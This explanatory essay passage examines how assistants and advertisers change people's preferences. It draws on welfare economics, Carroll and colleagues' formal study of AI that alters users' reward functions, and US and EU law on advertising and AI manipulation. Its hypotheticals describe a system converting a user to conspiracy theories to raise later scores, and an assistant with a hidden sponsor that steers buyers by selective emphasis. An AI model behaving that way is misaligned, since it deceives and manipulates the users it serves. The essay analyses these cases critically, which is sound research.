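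Bernheim and Rangel's approach can also give a range for gains and losses in money. Suppose each point is worth $1,000 a year to Ruth. Before the talks, she would have wanted an extra $10,000 a year to take the four-day week instead of the promotion. Afterwards, she would give up $5,000 a year to keep the four-day week. Switching to it is therefore worth between −$10,000 and $5,000 a year to her. Including more frames can widen this range but never narrow it.

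The rule favors neither set of tastes, but it gives no answer when an influence has reversed someone's choice, and those are the cases people argue about. To get one, the analyst must exclude a frame. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If the assistant had falsely told Ruth that her firm was about to sack its new managers, the analyst would have good reason to ignore what she chose afterwards.

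But Ruth hasn't misunderstood anything. An analyst who excludes her later choices as the product of manipulation will conclude that the promotion is better, while one who excludes her earlier choices on the grounds that she hadn't yet thought about her life will conclude that the four-day week is better. Both analysts have decided which of her tastes count before applying the rule.

### Training an assistant that can change the tastes it serves

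Developers face the same decision when they choose what to train an assistant to do. Micah Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, the system takes an action a and the world moves from state s to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step, and the goal of training is to find the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected total reward.

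Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever affects how the person rates things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same person can score the same step differently at different times. If one policy is best by all of these reward functions, the developer can choose it. Otherwise, the developer has to decide which scores to use.

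In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would rather not see them, so he scores the first step of this content at −100. But that step also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further step +100. If each step counts at the score Bob gives it at the time, the running total is −100, then 0, then +100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore always convert him.

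Planning less far ahead sometimes helps. Suppose Ruth would rate her life at 30 a month without the talks, 25 a month during the eight months in which she is changing, and 32 a month afterwards. Over one year, changing her would lose 8 × 5 = 40 points and gain only 4 × 2 = 8, so a system that planned a year ahead would leave her alone. Over five years, the gain would be 52 × 2 = 104 against the same loss, so a system that planned that far ahead would change her. But planning only one step ahead can favor clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

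Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can trap people in old preferences, or in a life they come to hate |
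| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Can't aim for anything better than that development, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
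| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the developer considers correct | The developer has to justify that choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |

Using the initial scores doesn't even guarantee that the system won't change people's tastes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that follows his initial scores will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

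The problem remains even if we follow Stigler and Becker in treating the person's cognitive state as part of the world and using one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once the developer has chosen an objective, but it doesn't help the developer choose one. Converting Bob is acceptable under the fixed function for real-time reward but not under the one for initial reward.

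What the scores represent also matters. Suppose the system makes a child practise the piano, which the child hates at first and later loves. The scores could be the same as Bob's, but many people would approve. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right objective.

Their own proposal, unambiguous desirability, resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule. A policy is acceptable only if every reachable version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among acceptable policies, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Bob's original self would object to the conspiracy theories, so the system leaves him alone.

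For Ruth, the result depends on what she would have done without the assistant. If she would have taken the promotion, the assistant must not steer her towards the four-day week, because her earlier self would rate it 10 points lower than the promotion. If she would have stayed in her job, the assistant may steer her towards either of the new ones, since her earlier and later selves both prefer them to staying. The rule then permits the change that her earlier self would have called giving up.

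Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either risk rewarding unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They are still fairly optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose tastes count. They also note that their model can't directly express people's attitudes to being changed, such as Crisp's desire not to be manipulated.

### Limits on influence instead of a single objective

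In *Constructive Alignment*, which is partly a reply to this work, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue that requiring unambiguous desirability would often amount to telling a system to do nothing, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They propose letting the system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within several limits.

One rule limits how far the system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline. For teaching software, the baseline might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. If Ruth's weights would otherwise have stayed the same, the assistant has moved them by 3 points, 1 for career and 2 for leisure. A cap of 2 would forbid this and a cap of 4 would allow it, whether or not the change was good for her. If the baseline is eight months of talks with a sensible friend, the friend might have changed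 her weights by the same amounts, and the shift counted against the cap would then be zero.

Another limit rules out a system that is expected to increase the factual errors that influence someone's preferences. This doesn't require a choice between earlier and later tastes, so it comes closest to the neutral standard sought in the other proposals. But it covers only beliefs. It would rule out the lie about sacked managers, but it doesn't apply to Ruth's case, because her beliefs about the jobs were accurate throughout. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that other limits could also be reasonable and that choosing them involves value judgements.

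*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns against relying too heavily on people's past preferences. In its experiments, the more closely a system stuck to them, the worse off the population was. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes giving some weight to a person's past, present and future selves. If only the earlier and later Ruth count, the four-day week scores higher when the earlier Ruth gets less than a third of the weight. This makes the disagreement precise, but the choice of weight is as arbitrary as it was for the laptops.

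Researchers could instead look at how the change happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift over time, developers need to understand why. A shift that comes from careful thought is a reason to follow the later judgements, but one that comes from no longer considering all the information may not be. Ruth's weights would be 2 and 3 either way, so researchers would need to find out whether she thought about the sister she hadn't seen for a year or just responded to the assistant's warmth.

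## How did American law come to treat advertising as information?

American judges and regulators have had to rule on advertising without an agreed way to judge changes in taste. Between the late 1950s and the early 1980s, some of them treated the power to persuade as a harm in itself. Judges and regulators later abandoned this approach and now mostly consider whether an advertisement gives people false beliefs.

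### Trade marks that inform and trade marks that attract

One early proposal to build the distinction into law concerned trade marks. Brown (1948), in *Advertising and the public interest*, accepted that advertising helps buyers when it tells them what is for sale and at what price. But he thought most advertising aimed to persuade, and that this used up resources without making the community richer. Litman, in *Breakfast with Batman*, quotes Brown's description of persuasive advertising as "a luxurious exercise in talking ourselves into spending our incomes".

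A trade mark can both inform and persuade. Buyers can tell from the name "Birch" that a laptop comes from the same firm as their last one, and after enough advertising the name itself may also appeal to them. If a rival puts "Birch" on its own laptops, people who trust the name will buy the wrong machine. If a bakery sells Birch bread, nobody will think the laptop firm baked it, but the name may become less distinctive. Brown would have let the courts stop the rival but not the bakery. The sellers of Sun-Kist oranges had recently lost a case like the bakery example, against an Illinois baker who sold Sun-Kist bread.

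Brown saw no public benefit in protecting the appeal of a name. Firms already had good reason to choose attractive names, and extra protection would shield them from competition and raise prices. His rule left persuasive advertising legal but didn't protect the appeal it created. It was also easy to apply, because a court only had to decide whether buyers were likely to be confused, not whether an advertisement had informed them or changed their tastes.

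Most courts already decided cases roughly this way, but Litman describes how they later found confusion where it was less and less likely. When a gay-rights group in New York called its street patrol the Pink Panther Patrol, the film studio MGM sued and won, because the judge thought people might believe the studio had approved the name. In 1995, Congress let owners of famous marks stop uses that weaken a mark's distinctiveness even if they confuse nobody, so if Birch were famous enough, the bakery would now have to change its name.

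### When advertising power counted as a harm

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both antitrust and consumer protection law, challenged persuasion more directly. In 1957, Procter & Gamble, the country's largest advertiser, bought Clorox, which had 48.8% of national household bleach sales. Procter made no bleach, so the purchase didn't remove an existing competitor. The FTC objected partly because Procter's size earned it discounts on advertising. Broadcasting Telecasting (1963), a trade magazine, reported the FTC's estimate that Clorox could get at least a third more television time for the same money under Procter.

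In 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FTC against Procter's merger with Clorox. The Court said that all liquid bleach was chemically identical, yet Clorox sold for as much as its rivals or more. The FTC had attributed this largely to promotion, and Clorox spent about 9% of its sales revenue on advertising alone. The Court held that a new firm would be more reluctant to compete with Procter than with an independent Clorox, and that the merger removed Procter as a likely entrant into the bleach market.

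Buyers may have been less attached to Clorox than this implies. According to a footnote in the opinion, Purex, the second-largest bleach maker, launched a new bleach in Erie, Pennsylvania, and took a third of the market in five months. Clorox's share fell from 52% to 35%. Clorox won its customers back with television commercials, but also with lower prices and a discounted ironing board cover.

Justice Harlan agreed with the result but not with the low opinion of advertising. In his concurrence, he argued that buyers learn about the alternatives from advertising and that a brand name can assure them of quality. He noted evidence that some local bleaches varied in strength, so a careful buyer might have had a reason to choose Clorox. He also thought people's willingness to pay more for advertised brands showed the value of that assurance. The study of pharmacists' aspirin purchases gives a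 reason to doubt this last argument, since the people who know most about headache remedies are the least willing to pay the premium.

A federal appeals court applied the Clorox decision to scouring pads later that year, in *General Foods Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1967). General Foods had bought S.O.S., which split the steel wool pad market almost equally with Brillo, and had raised spending on television advertising from about $1.25 million a year to $2.25 million.

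| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| S.O.S. share of national sales | 49.4% (1959) | 56% (1962) |
| Brillo's sales | $14.9 million (1959) | $14.3 million (1962) |
| S.O.S. share of S.O.S. and Brillo sales in New York | 15.1% (1959) | 31.8% (1963) |

General Foods said it had revived a stagnant contest between Brillo and S.O.S. The court found the figures inconclusive and upheld the order to sell S.O.S., partly because the pads were "functionally identical" and the merger had raised "psychological barriers" to new competitors. The figures are consistent with both accounts. Brillo had outsold S.O.S. nearly six to one in New York, and advertising broke that dominance, as defenders of advertising would expect. But if the pads were the same, the buyers who switched may have gained nothing.

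Woodcock (2018), in *The Obsolescence of Advertising in the Information Age*, reads both decisions as holding that advertising without information is anticompetitive. A narrower reading seems safer, since both cases were about mergers and neither stopped anyone from advertising. Cheap television time would also have helped a firm whose commercials contained only facts.

The FTC's case against the maker of ReaLemon lemon juice came closer to what Woodcock wants. In 1982, another appeals court held that the company had illegally kept its monopoly by relying on its brand image while matching a rival's prices. But the Supreme Court vacated that judgment the next year, after President Reagan's appointees had changed the FTC's position. Woodcock still calls the decision good law, although a vacated judgment isn't binding.

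### Why the campaign stalled

Bleach, steel wool and lemon juice were convenient targets for the FTC because the brands hardly differed, so it could argue that advertising gave buyers no useful information about their differences. This tested the product instead of the message, and the test was rough, because buyers can still learn from an advertisement that one of two identical bleaches is cheaper.

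It failed altogether for products that did differ. In 1980, the FTC dismissed its case against a wine merger, noting that wines vary in price, quality and use. A judge at the agency rejected its case against the breakfast cereal makers in 1981, and the FTC dismissed the last case, about Maxwell House coffee, in 1984. It said consumers had "gained valuable information from Maxwell House promotions".

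Politics mattered too. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan both disowned the cereal case in the last week of the 1980 presidential campaign, according to the economist F. M. Scherer, who had worked at the FTC and whom Woodcock quotes. They did so in speeches in Michigan, where Kellogg has its headquarters. But later administrations of both parties didn't revive the FTC's campaign, which suggests that the change of view had causes beyond one election.

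### Spectacles, prescriptions and electricity

Some of the evidence for the new view came from eyeglass prices. In the early 1960s, some American states banned opticians and optometrists from advertising and others didn't. In *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972), Lee Benham compared what people in the two groups of states paid for glasses in 1963.

| Where people bought their glasses | Average price |
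|---|---|
| States with a complete ban on advertising | $33.04 |
| States with no restrictions | $26.34 |
| North Carolina, among the most restrictive states | $37.48 |
| Texas and the District of Columbia, among the least restrictive | $17.98 |

Glasses cost about 25% more under a complete advertising ban, and more than twice as much in the extreme comparison. Stigler's account of search predicts this, because advertising makes it easier to find a cheap seller. States that banned only price advertising had slightly higher prices than states with no restrictions, so even advertising without prices may have helped buyers find the larger, cheaper shops.

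States with advertising bans often had other rules that protected opticians from competition, and those rules could explain part of the gap. Cheaper glasses might also have been worse. For a 1980 study, FTC staff had trained buyers get eye exams and buy glasses in different cities. Prices were lower where the professions could advertise, and the average quality was no worse.

When Brown was writing, the First Amendment's protection of free speech didn't cover commercial advertising. The Supreme Court changed this in 1976 in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council*. Under Virginia law, a pharmacist who advertised the price of a prescription drug was guilty of professional misconduct. In one part of the state, the price of the antibiotic tetracycline ranged from $1.20 to $9.00. The Court struck down the rule, reasoning that a market economy depends on buyers'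 decisions, which should be "intelligent and well informed".

Virginia argued that price advertising would draw customers to cheap, careless pharmacists. The Court replied that the state could regulate pharmacists' standards directly but couldn't keep customers ignorant for their own good. The Court's reply fits DellaVigna and Gentzkow's point that messages affecting only beliefs can't harm fully rational people. Justice Rehnquist, the only dissenter, worried instead about advertisements that would urge sleepless people to ask their doctors for a sedative, which might increase demand for drugs without giving any price information.

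In 1980, the Court set out and applied a general four-step test in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission of New York*. New York's regulator had itself tried to separate two kinds of advertising. To save energy, it banned electricity companies from promoting electricity use but let them publish information, for example about shifting use away from peak hours.

| Step | Question | Answer in this case |
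|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the advertising about something lawful, and not misleading? | Yes, so the First Amendment protects it |
| 2 | Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it? | Yes, saving energy |
| 3 | Does the restriction directly advance that interest? | Yes, because promotion increases the use of electricity |
| 4 | Does the restriction go no further than necessary? | No, it also stopped companies from promoting efficient devices such as heat pumps |

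The company therefore won. The Court accepted at the third step that promotion raises demand, but did not consider the promotion any less protected for that reason. It also rejected the argument that a monopoly's advertising has no value to customers, reasoning that they still have to decide whether to use electricity and how much.

### Advertising that states no facts

The reasoning in these cases is that advertising deserves protection because it gives buyers information, but the test protects much more than information. Suppose a state banned laptop commercials that contain only music and beautiful scenery. These commercials promote a lawful product and mislead nobody, so they pass the first step of the test despite lacking such information. Nelson's argument that buyers can learn something about a firm even from empty advertising could justify protecting them, but only where that argument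 holds.

The state would then have to name a substantial interest. Preventing people from caring more about looks might not count as one. The state would also face the problem of Ruth's job, since it would have to explain why people's earlier tastes deserved protection from their later ones.

Later decisions are mixed. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the Court let Texas ban optometrists from using trade names, partly because a trade name has no meaning of its own and gives no information about price or quality until customers learn to associate it with them. The Court relied heavily on the risk that trade names would mislead patients, which is a concern about beliefs, though its point about meaning sounds like a rule against empty persuasion.

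*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) leaves less room to regulate persuasion. Vermont had restricted the use of pharmacy records to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors. The Court struck down the law and said a state can't suppress speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. A law against advertising that changes people's tastes would have to overcome that objection, even if the advertising contained no facts.

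### What counts as deception

Regulators still policed misleading influence after the antitrust campaign. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices. Even a true claim that a battery lasts "up to eight hours" could be deceptive if buyers reasonably expect eight hours of normal use.

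The test covers beliefs about evidence as well as beliefs about products. In 1965, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a commercial in which Rapid Shave cream seemed to soften sandpaper enough to shave it. The commercial actually used sand on a sheet of clear plastic. The Court held that it was deceptive to let viewers think they were seeing a real test, whether or not the cream could shave sandpaper.

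The test doesn't cover changes in weights, because these don't have to involve a false belief. In its 1983 statement, the FTC even says it generally won't bring cases over subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell.

It also generally exempts puffery, exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, such as "the most beautiful laptop ever made". Courts apply a similar rule when companies sue each other. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000, an appeals court held that the slogan alone was only an opinion, but that it became a misleading claim of fact when it appeared with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.

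The puffery rule rests on the assumption that a claim nobody believes can't do any harm. That would be true if advertising worked only by getting people to believe what it says. But firms pay a lot to repeat puffery. Some buyers may believe it, and the rule would leave them unprotected. Puffery may also work by keeping a brand in mind or making it more appealing, and the deception test isn't designed to detect either effect.

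### When a ban on claims kept buyers uninformed

Breakfast cereal advertising offers some of the best evidence for a law that focuses on false beliefs and otherwise lets sellers speak. Until the mid-1980s, American food regulators treated a claim that a food could help prevent disease much like a claim for an unapproved drug. In 1984, Kellogg defied this policy by working with the National Cancer Institute to promote All-Bran, linking fibre to a lower risk of some cancers. Other producers followed.

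Pauline Ippolito and Alan Mathios studied the change in *Information, Advertising and Health Choices* (1990). Scientists and public agencies had publicised the possible benefits of fibre for years, but the average fibre content of the cereals people bought had hardly changed. It rose after the health claims began, and producers introduced more high-fibre cereals. The claims also seemed to reach groups that the earlier publicity had largely missed.

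This looks like informative influence, since buyers moved towards cereals with more fibre. But the data can't rule out that months of commercials about cancer also made people give more weight to their health. The science is also less clear now. Two large trials published in 2000 found that eating more fibre didn't stop precancerous growths in the bowel from coming back within a few years, although studies of people's ordinary diets still link fibre to lower risk. Kellogg's claim matched expert opinion at the time, which is probably the most a regulator can ask of a seller.

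### Has online search made advertising unnecessary?

Woodcock thinks the law adopted the informative view just as it was going out of date. Buyers can now find prices and specifications on shops' websites, and read other customers' reviews to learn what a product is like to use. A firm that wants to show confidence in its product by spending money could give the money to charity and publish the amount. He argues that advertising is therefore no longer needed for information. Yet American firms still spent about $200 billion on it in 2016, and he concludes that most of this pays for persuasion.

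He would ban nearly all advertising outside firms' own websites and the product pages of online shops, by treating it as illegal monopolisation. He also argues that the First Amendment should no longer protect it, because advertising that conveys no useful information deserves no more protection than false advertising.

Woodcock explains the harm by distinguishing people's considered preferences from their impulses. He compares buyers to tourists in London who step into the road after looking the wrong way. They don't want to be run over, but habit overrides that preference. The distinction explains how repetition could make someone grab a familiar bottle of bleach without changing their weights. It doesn't help with someone like Ruth, who has thought about her new preferences and endorses them.

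Woodcock grants that people may enjoy advertising or the prestige it creates, but he argues that innovation matters more and that persuasion weakens the reward for making better products. He compares the best Super Bowl commercial with the invention of television, but nobody has to choose between commercials and televisions. The relevant comparison is between the innovation lost through persuasion and the pleasure that would be lost through a ban, and he estimates neither. Advertising can also help innovators by letting people know about their products.

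The cereal study suggests a stronger reply. Information about fibre was already available, but it had little effect until sellers showed it to people who weren't looking for it. Woodcock answers that anyone can search for "the products I probably don't know that I need", and that people who don't search have shown they prefer not to know. But someone who has never heard of a product can't judge whether searching is worth the effort, and few people would research a pot of yogurt. Without advertising, they might keep buying the brands they know, which would protect the established firms that Woodcock wants to expose to competition.

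His constitutional argument faces a more direct obstacle in the Virginia case. Rehnquist pointed out there that customers could ask pharmacists for their prices. The majority answered in a footnote that it knew of no general principle letting the government limit speech when listeners could get the same message by seeking out the speaker. A court would have to abandon that position to accept that online search has ended advertising's protection.

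### When the assistant is the search tool

An assistant without a sponsor would strengthen Woodcock's case. It can read the specifications and hundreds of reviews, then suggest a product the user didn't know existed. It could do this while answering a question about something else, so the user wouldn't need to run the rather unlikely search Woodcock describes. People would then have less need of advertisements to learn what is on the market.

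But Woodcock's proposal depends on keeping the places where people look things up separate from the places where firms promote themselves. He leaves firms' own websites alone because a ban there would remove facts that buyers can't get elsewhere, and he accepts that the persuasion on those sites can't be separated from the information. A sponsored assistant could also combine persuasion and information. If one answer corrects a user's mistake about the Birch's battery and praises the Birch's finish, banning the answer would remove the correction too. The more people rely on the assistant for facts, the stronger the reason to leave its answers alone, even though it would also have more opportunity to change what they want.

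Advertisements shown below an answer are easier to deal with, because a regulator could remove them without changing the answer. Firms would then have more reason to influence the answer itself, perhaps by writing their product pages and encouraging reviews with assistants in mind. Woodcock acknowledges that some online reviews are fake, but says reviews can't be as biased as advertising, which the seller controls completely. People who read reviews themselves can compare several and notice when one sounds like a sales pitch, but if they see only an assistant's summary, they have to rely on the assistant to notice.

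## Which rules apply to an assistant that influences its users?

An assistant can also favour a product without sounding like a sales pitch. Suppose the maker of the Birch secretly pays for promotion. The assistant tells a user, accurately, that the Birch runs for eight hours on a charge, weighs 1.2 kilos and has a screen bright enough to use outdoors. It calls the Alder, which costs $150 less, "a capable laptop, though whether it suits you will depend on how you use it". That is true of both laptops. The user buys the Birch, but would have bought the Alder if the assistant had described both equally fully.

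Whether this answer breaks a rule depends on whether the rule is about the user's beliefs, the method of influence, the harm or the payment.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published that month, list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

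| Condition | The answer about the Birch |
|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI system on the market or uses it | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable |
| These aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or do impair it, and so change what they decide | Probably met |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Probably not met |

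The second condition is about method. According to the guidelines, people don't notice a subliminal technique, or don't notice how it works or what it does to their decisions, opinions or values. This is a rare case of a regulator mentioning values. But the guidelines' examples are things like images that flash past too quickly to see, whereas the user can read the flat description of the Alder. Ruth could also see the warmth her assistant showed whenever she complained about work, although she could have missed both the pattern and its effect on her.

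"Deceptive" fits the laptop case better, because the guidelines include misleading information as well as false information. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that, under the guidelines, it is enough for the system to use the technique, even if nobody intended the deception. So the developer couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody told the assistant to be vague about rivals and that it learned to do so in training because such answers sold more sponsored laptops.

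The third condition is mostly about beliefs. A user who knows the facts about both laptops but has come to care more about looks can still make an informed decision in the ordinary sense. The guidelines also allow what they call lawful persuasion, which, as DLA Piper quotes them, "appeals to reason and emotions, but explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". Personalised advertising is also "not inherently manipulative", according to a passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, provided it avoids the forbidden techniques and doesn't exploit people's vulnerabilities. The talk about the Birch's looks would therefore probably be lawful if the assistant explained that the laptop's maker was paying for the talk.

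The assistant in our case hides the payment, so its influence can't be defended as lawful persuasion. The ban probably still doesn't apply, because it requires significant harm and the user has lost $150 at most. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, describes significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on someone's health or financial interests. The same method could easily cause that much harm if applied to a pension. Suppose €100,000 grows by 5% a year in one fund but by only 4% in a sponsored fund with higher charges. After 20 years, the first fund would hold about €265,000 and the second about €219,000.

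The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might argue that a million users who each overpay by $150 have together suffered significant harm. But the European Commission's view is that authorities should read the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions.

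### European consumer law

The main test in the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* of 2005 is whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The harm doesn't have to be significant, so buying the wrong laptop is enough. The average consumer is defined as reasonably well informed, observant and careful, though in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such a consumer can still have cognitive biases.

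The directive gives a regulator two ways to challenge true statements. A practice can be misleading because of its overall presentation, even if every fact in it is correct. It can also mislead by omission, if a trader leaves out or obscures information that the average consumer needs, or doesn't make the practice's commercial purpose clear.

The missing facts about the Alder are the harder omission to prove. A shop that sells only the Birch has no general duty to list its rivals' strengths. But a user who asks an assistant to compare two laptops will probably take a vague description of one to mean that it has few strengths. The hidden payment is a simpler case, because nothing in the conversation tells the user that the answer is advertising. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including failing to disclose that a company paid for a higher place in search results.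 Courts would have to decide whether an assistant's answer is a search result, and whether a warmer description counts as a higher place.

The directive also forbids undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A flat description puts no pressure on the user, but an assistant would come closer to undue influence by telling a lonely user that it would be hurt if they ignored its advice.

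Like the AI Act's third condition, all these tests are about informed decisions. Under the directive's preamble, product placement and brand differentiation may legitimately affect how people see products. British law uses much the same test, and the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*, also lists 32 practices that are unfair in all circumstances.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that would keep its substance and apply directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so the directive still governs assistants.

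Article 10 of the proposal would forbid any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". It could cover manipulation that doesn't change beliefs, and it doesn't require significant harm. But it was written for the design of websites and apps, and it isn't obvious that an assistant's choice of words is part of an interface. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Such a ban would have mattered for assistants that know their users well, but the blog points out that the draft article on personalised advertising doesn't contain one.

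### Disguised advertising in the United States

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulation by AI. The main rule is still the FTC's deception test. The FTC could argue that the answer misleads users about the Alder, but it would need evidence of how people interpret a vague sentence.

The FTC could more easily show that users were wrong about the assistant's independence. In a 2015 policy statement on advertisements that look like something else, the FTC said that hiding the source of a message can be deceptive even if everything it says about the product is true. It applied the same principle in 2020 to LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. According to the FTC, the site called its rankings objective but ranked companies higher if they paid. LendEDU settled for $350,000. An assistant that compares laptops while taking money from one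 of the makers is in a similar position.

The FTC's endorsement guides support the same conclusion. Under the guides, anyone who endorses a product should disclose a payment that the audience wouldn't expect and that would affect how much they trust the endorsement. Since 2023, an endorser has only needed to appear to be a person, group or institution, so a chatbot could qualify.

If the assistant clearly disclosed the payment, the FTC would have only the harder argument about the Alder. The user might not be much better off, since "Sponsored" labels barely helped people in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

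Some states have rules for particular kinds of chatbot. Under a 2025 Utah law, a mental health chatbot may not advertise a product in conversation unless it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses who is behind it. The company also may not use what people tell the chatbot to choose which products to advertise to them. The law therefore restricts how the company persuades as well as requiring disclosure, since the company can't use a person's distress to pick the product most likely to tempt them. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime, so it doesn't affect ordinary product sales. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC wanted the information for a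 study and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### What if assistants had the duties of financial advisers?

Financial advisers can also steer clients with true statements, and the law on advisers focuses largely on their interests. In 1963, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on Capital Gains Research Bureau, a firm that published an investment newsletter. The firm bought shares, recommended them to subscribers as long-term investments, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose. The Court held that the firm had to disclose this practice, even if no one proved that it had meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money, because a conflict of interest could bias its advice "consciously or unconsciously".

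This is a duty of loyalty. If it applied to assistants, the developer would breach it by secretly taking the Birch maker's money, even if the user ignored the advice and bought the Alder. A court wouldn't need to find out whether the flat description changed the user's beliefs or weights, or why the assistant was so vague.

Advisers and brokers also have a duty to recommend products that suit the client. Under the traditional suitability rule, an American broker must have good reason to think an investment fits the customer's finances, aims and tolerance for risk. An assistant with the same duty would have to ask what the laptop was for. It couldn't recommend the Birch, with its eight-hour battery, to someone who works for ten hours away from a socket. But the user in our case would probably manage well with a Birch, so the flat description of the Alder wouldn't break the rule. Since 2020,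 American brokers have had to meet a stricter standard with ordinary investors, which requires them to act in the customer's best interest and not put their own interests first.

Suitability also has a weakness when tastes can change. An adviser could get a cautious client excited about taking risks, then recommend a risky fund that suits the client's new attitude. Likewise, the talk about looks makes the Birch laptop more suitable for the user. A rule that checks only the final match uses the subsequent standard, because it judges the choice by tastes the adviser helped to create. A duty of loyalty would let a regulator object only if the assistant's developer gained from the change. It wouldn't cover an assistant with no sponsor that habitually praises design.

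Regulators can also forbid conflicts of interest instead of requiring disclosure. Britain banned financial advisers from taking commission on new retail investment products at the end of 2012. A similar rule for assistants would forbid payment for recommendations, although a company that sold advertisements beside the answers would still have some reason to please advertisers. In 2023 the SEC, the American securities regulator, proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use technology such as AI to guide investors. They would have had to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

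Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act is the most detailed attempt to apply the idea to shopping. It covers software that can make contracts for consumers. Users could let such an agent buy things without asking them each time, but if its provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry call this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". For example, an agent funded by subscriptions could buy the laptop without asking, but it would need the user's confirmation if its provider earned commission on the Birch.

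The law professor Christoph Busch, quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), welcomes the proposal because existing EU laws on AI and online platforms don't deal with buying agents. But confirmation gives the laptop user only a little protection, because they would learn that the Birch's maker was paying but still have only a vague sentence about the Alder for comparison. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the proposal as a whole leaves too much of the work to users. Article 26 may also not apply to an assistant that gives advice but can't buy anything. It exempts financial services too, which leaves pension funds to the separate rules on financial advice.

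In the United States, Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* compares the problem it targets to hiring an estate agent who secretly works for the seller. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill, now S. 5051, would let people choose an independent agent to act for them on large platforms and require the agent's provider to register and certify that it met certain duties. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

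### What the companies promise

Developers' own rules deal more directly with an assistant that misleads people by what it emphasises. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, says the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. The October 2025 version counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should basically never deceive people, and it counts false impressions created through "technically true statements or selective framings" as deception. The answer about the Birch fits both descriptions.

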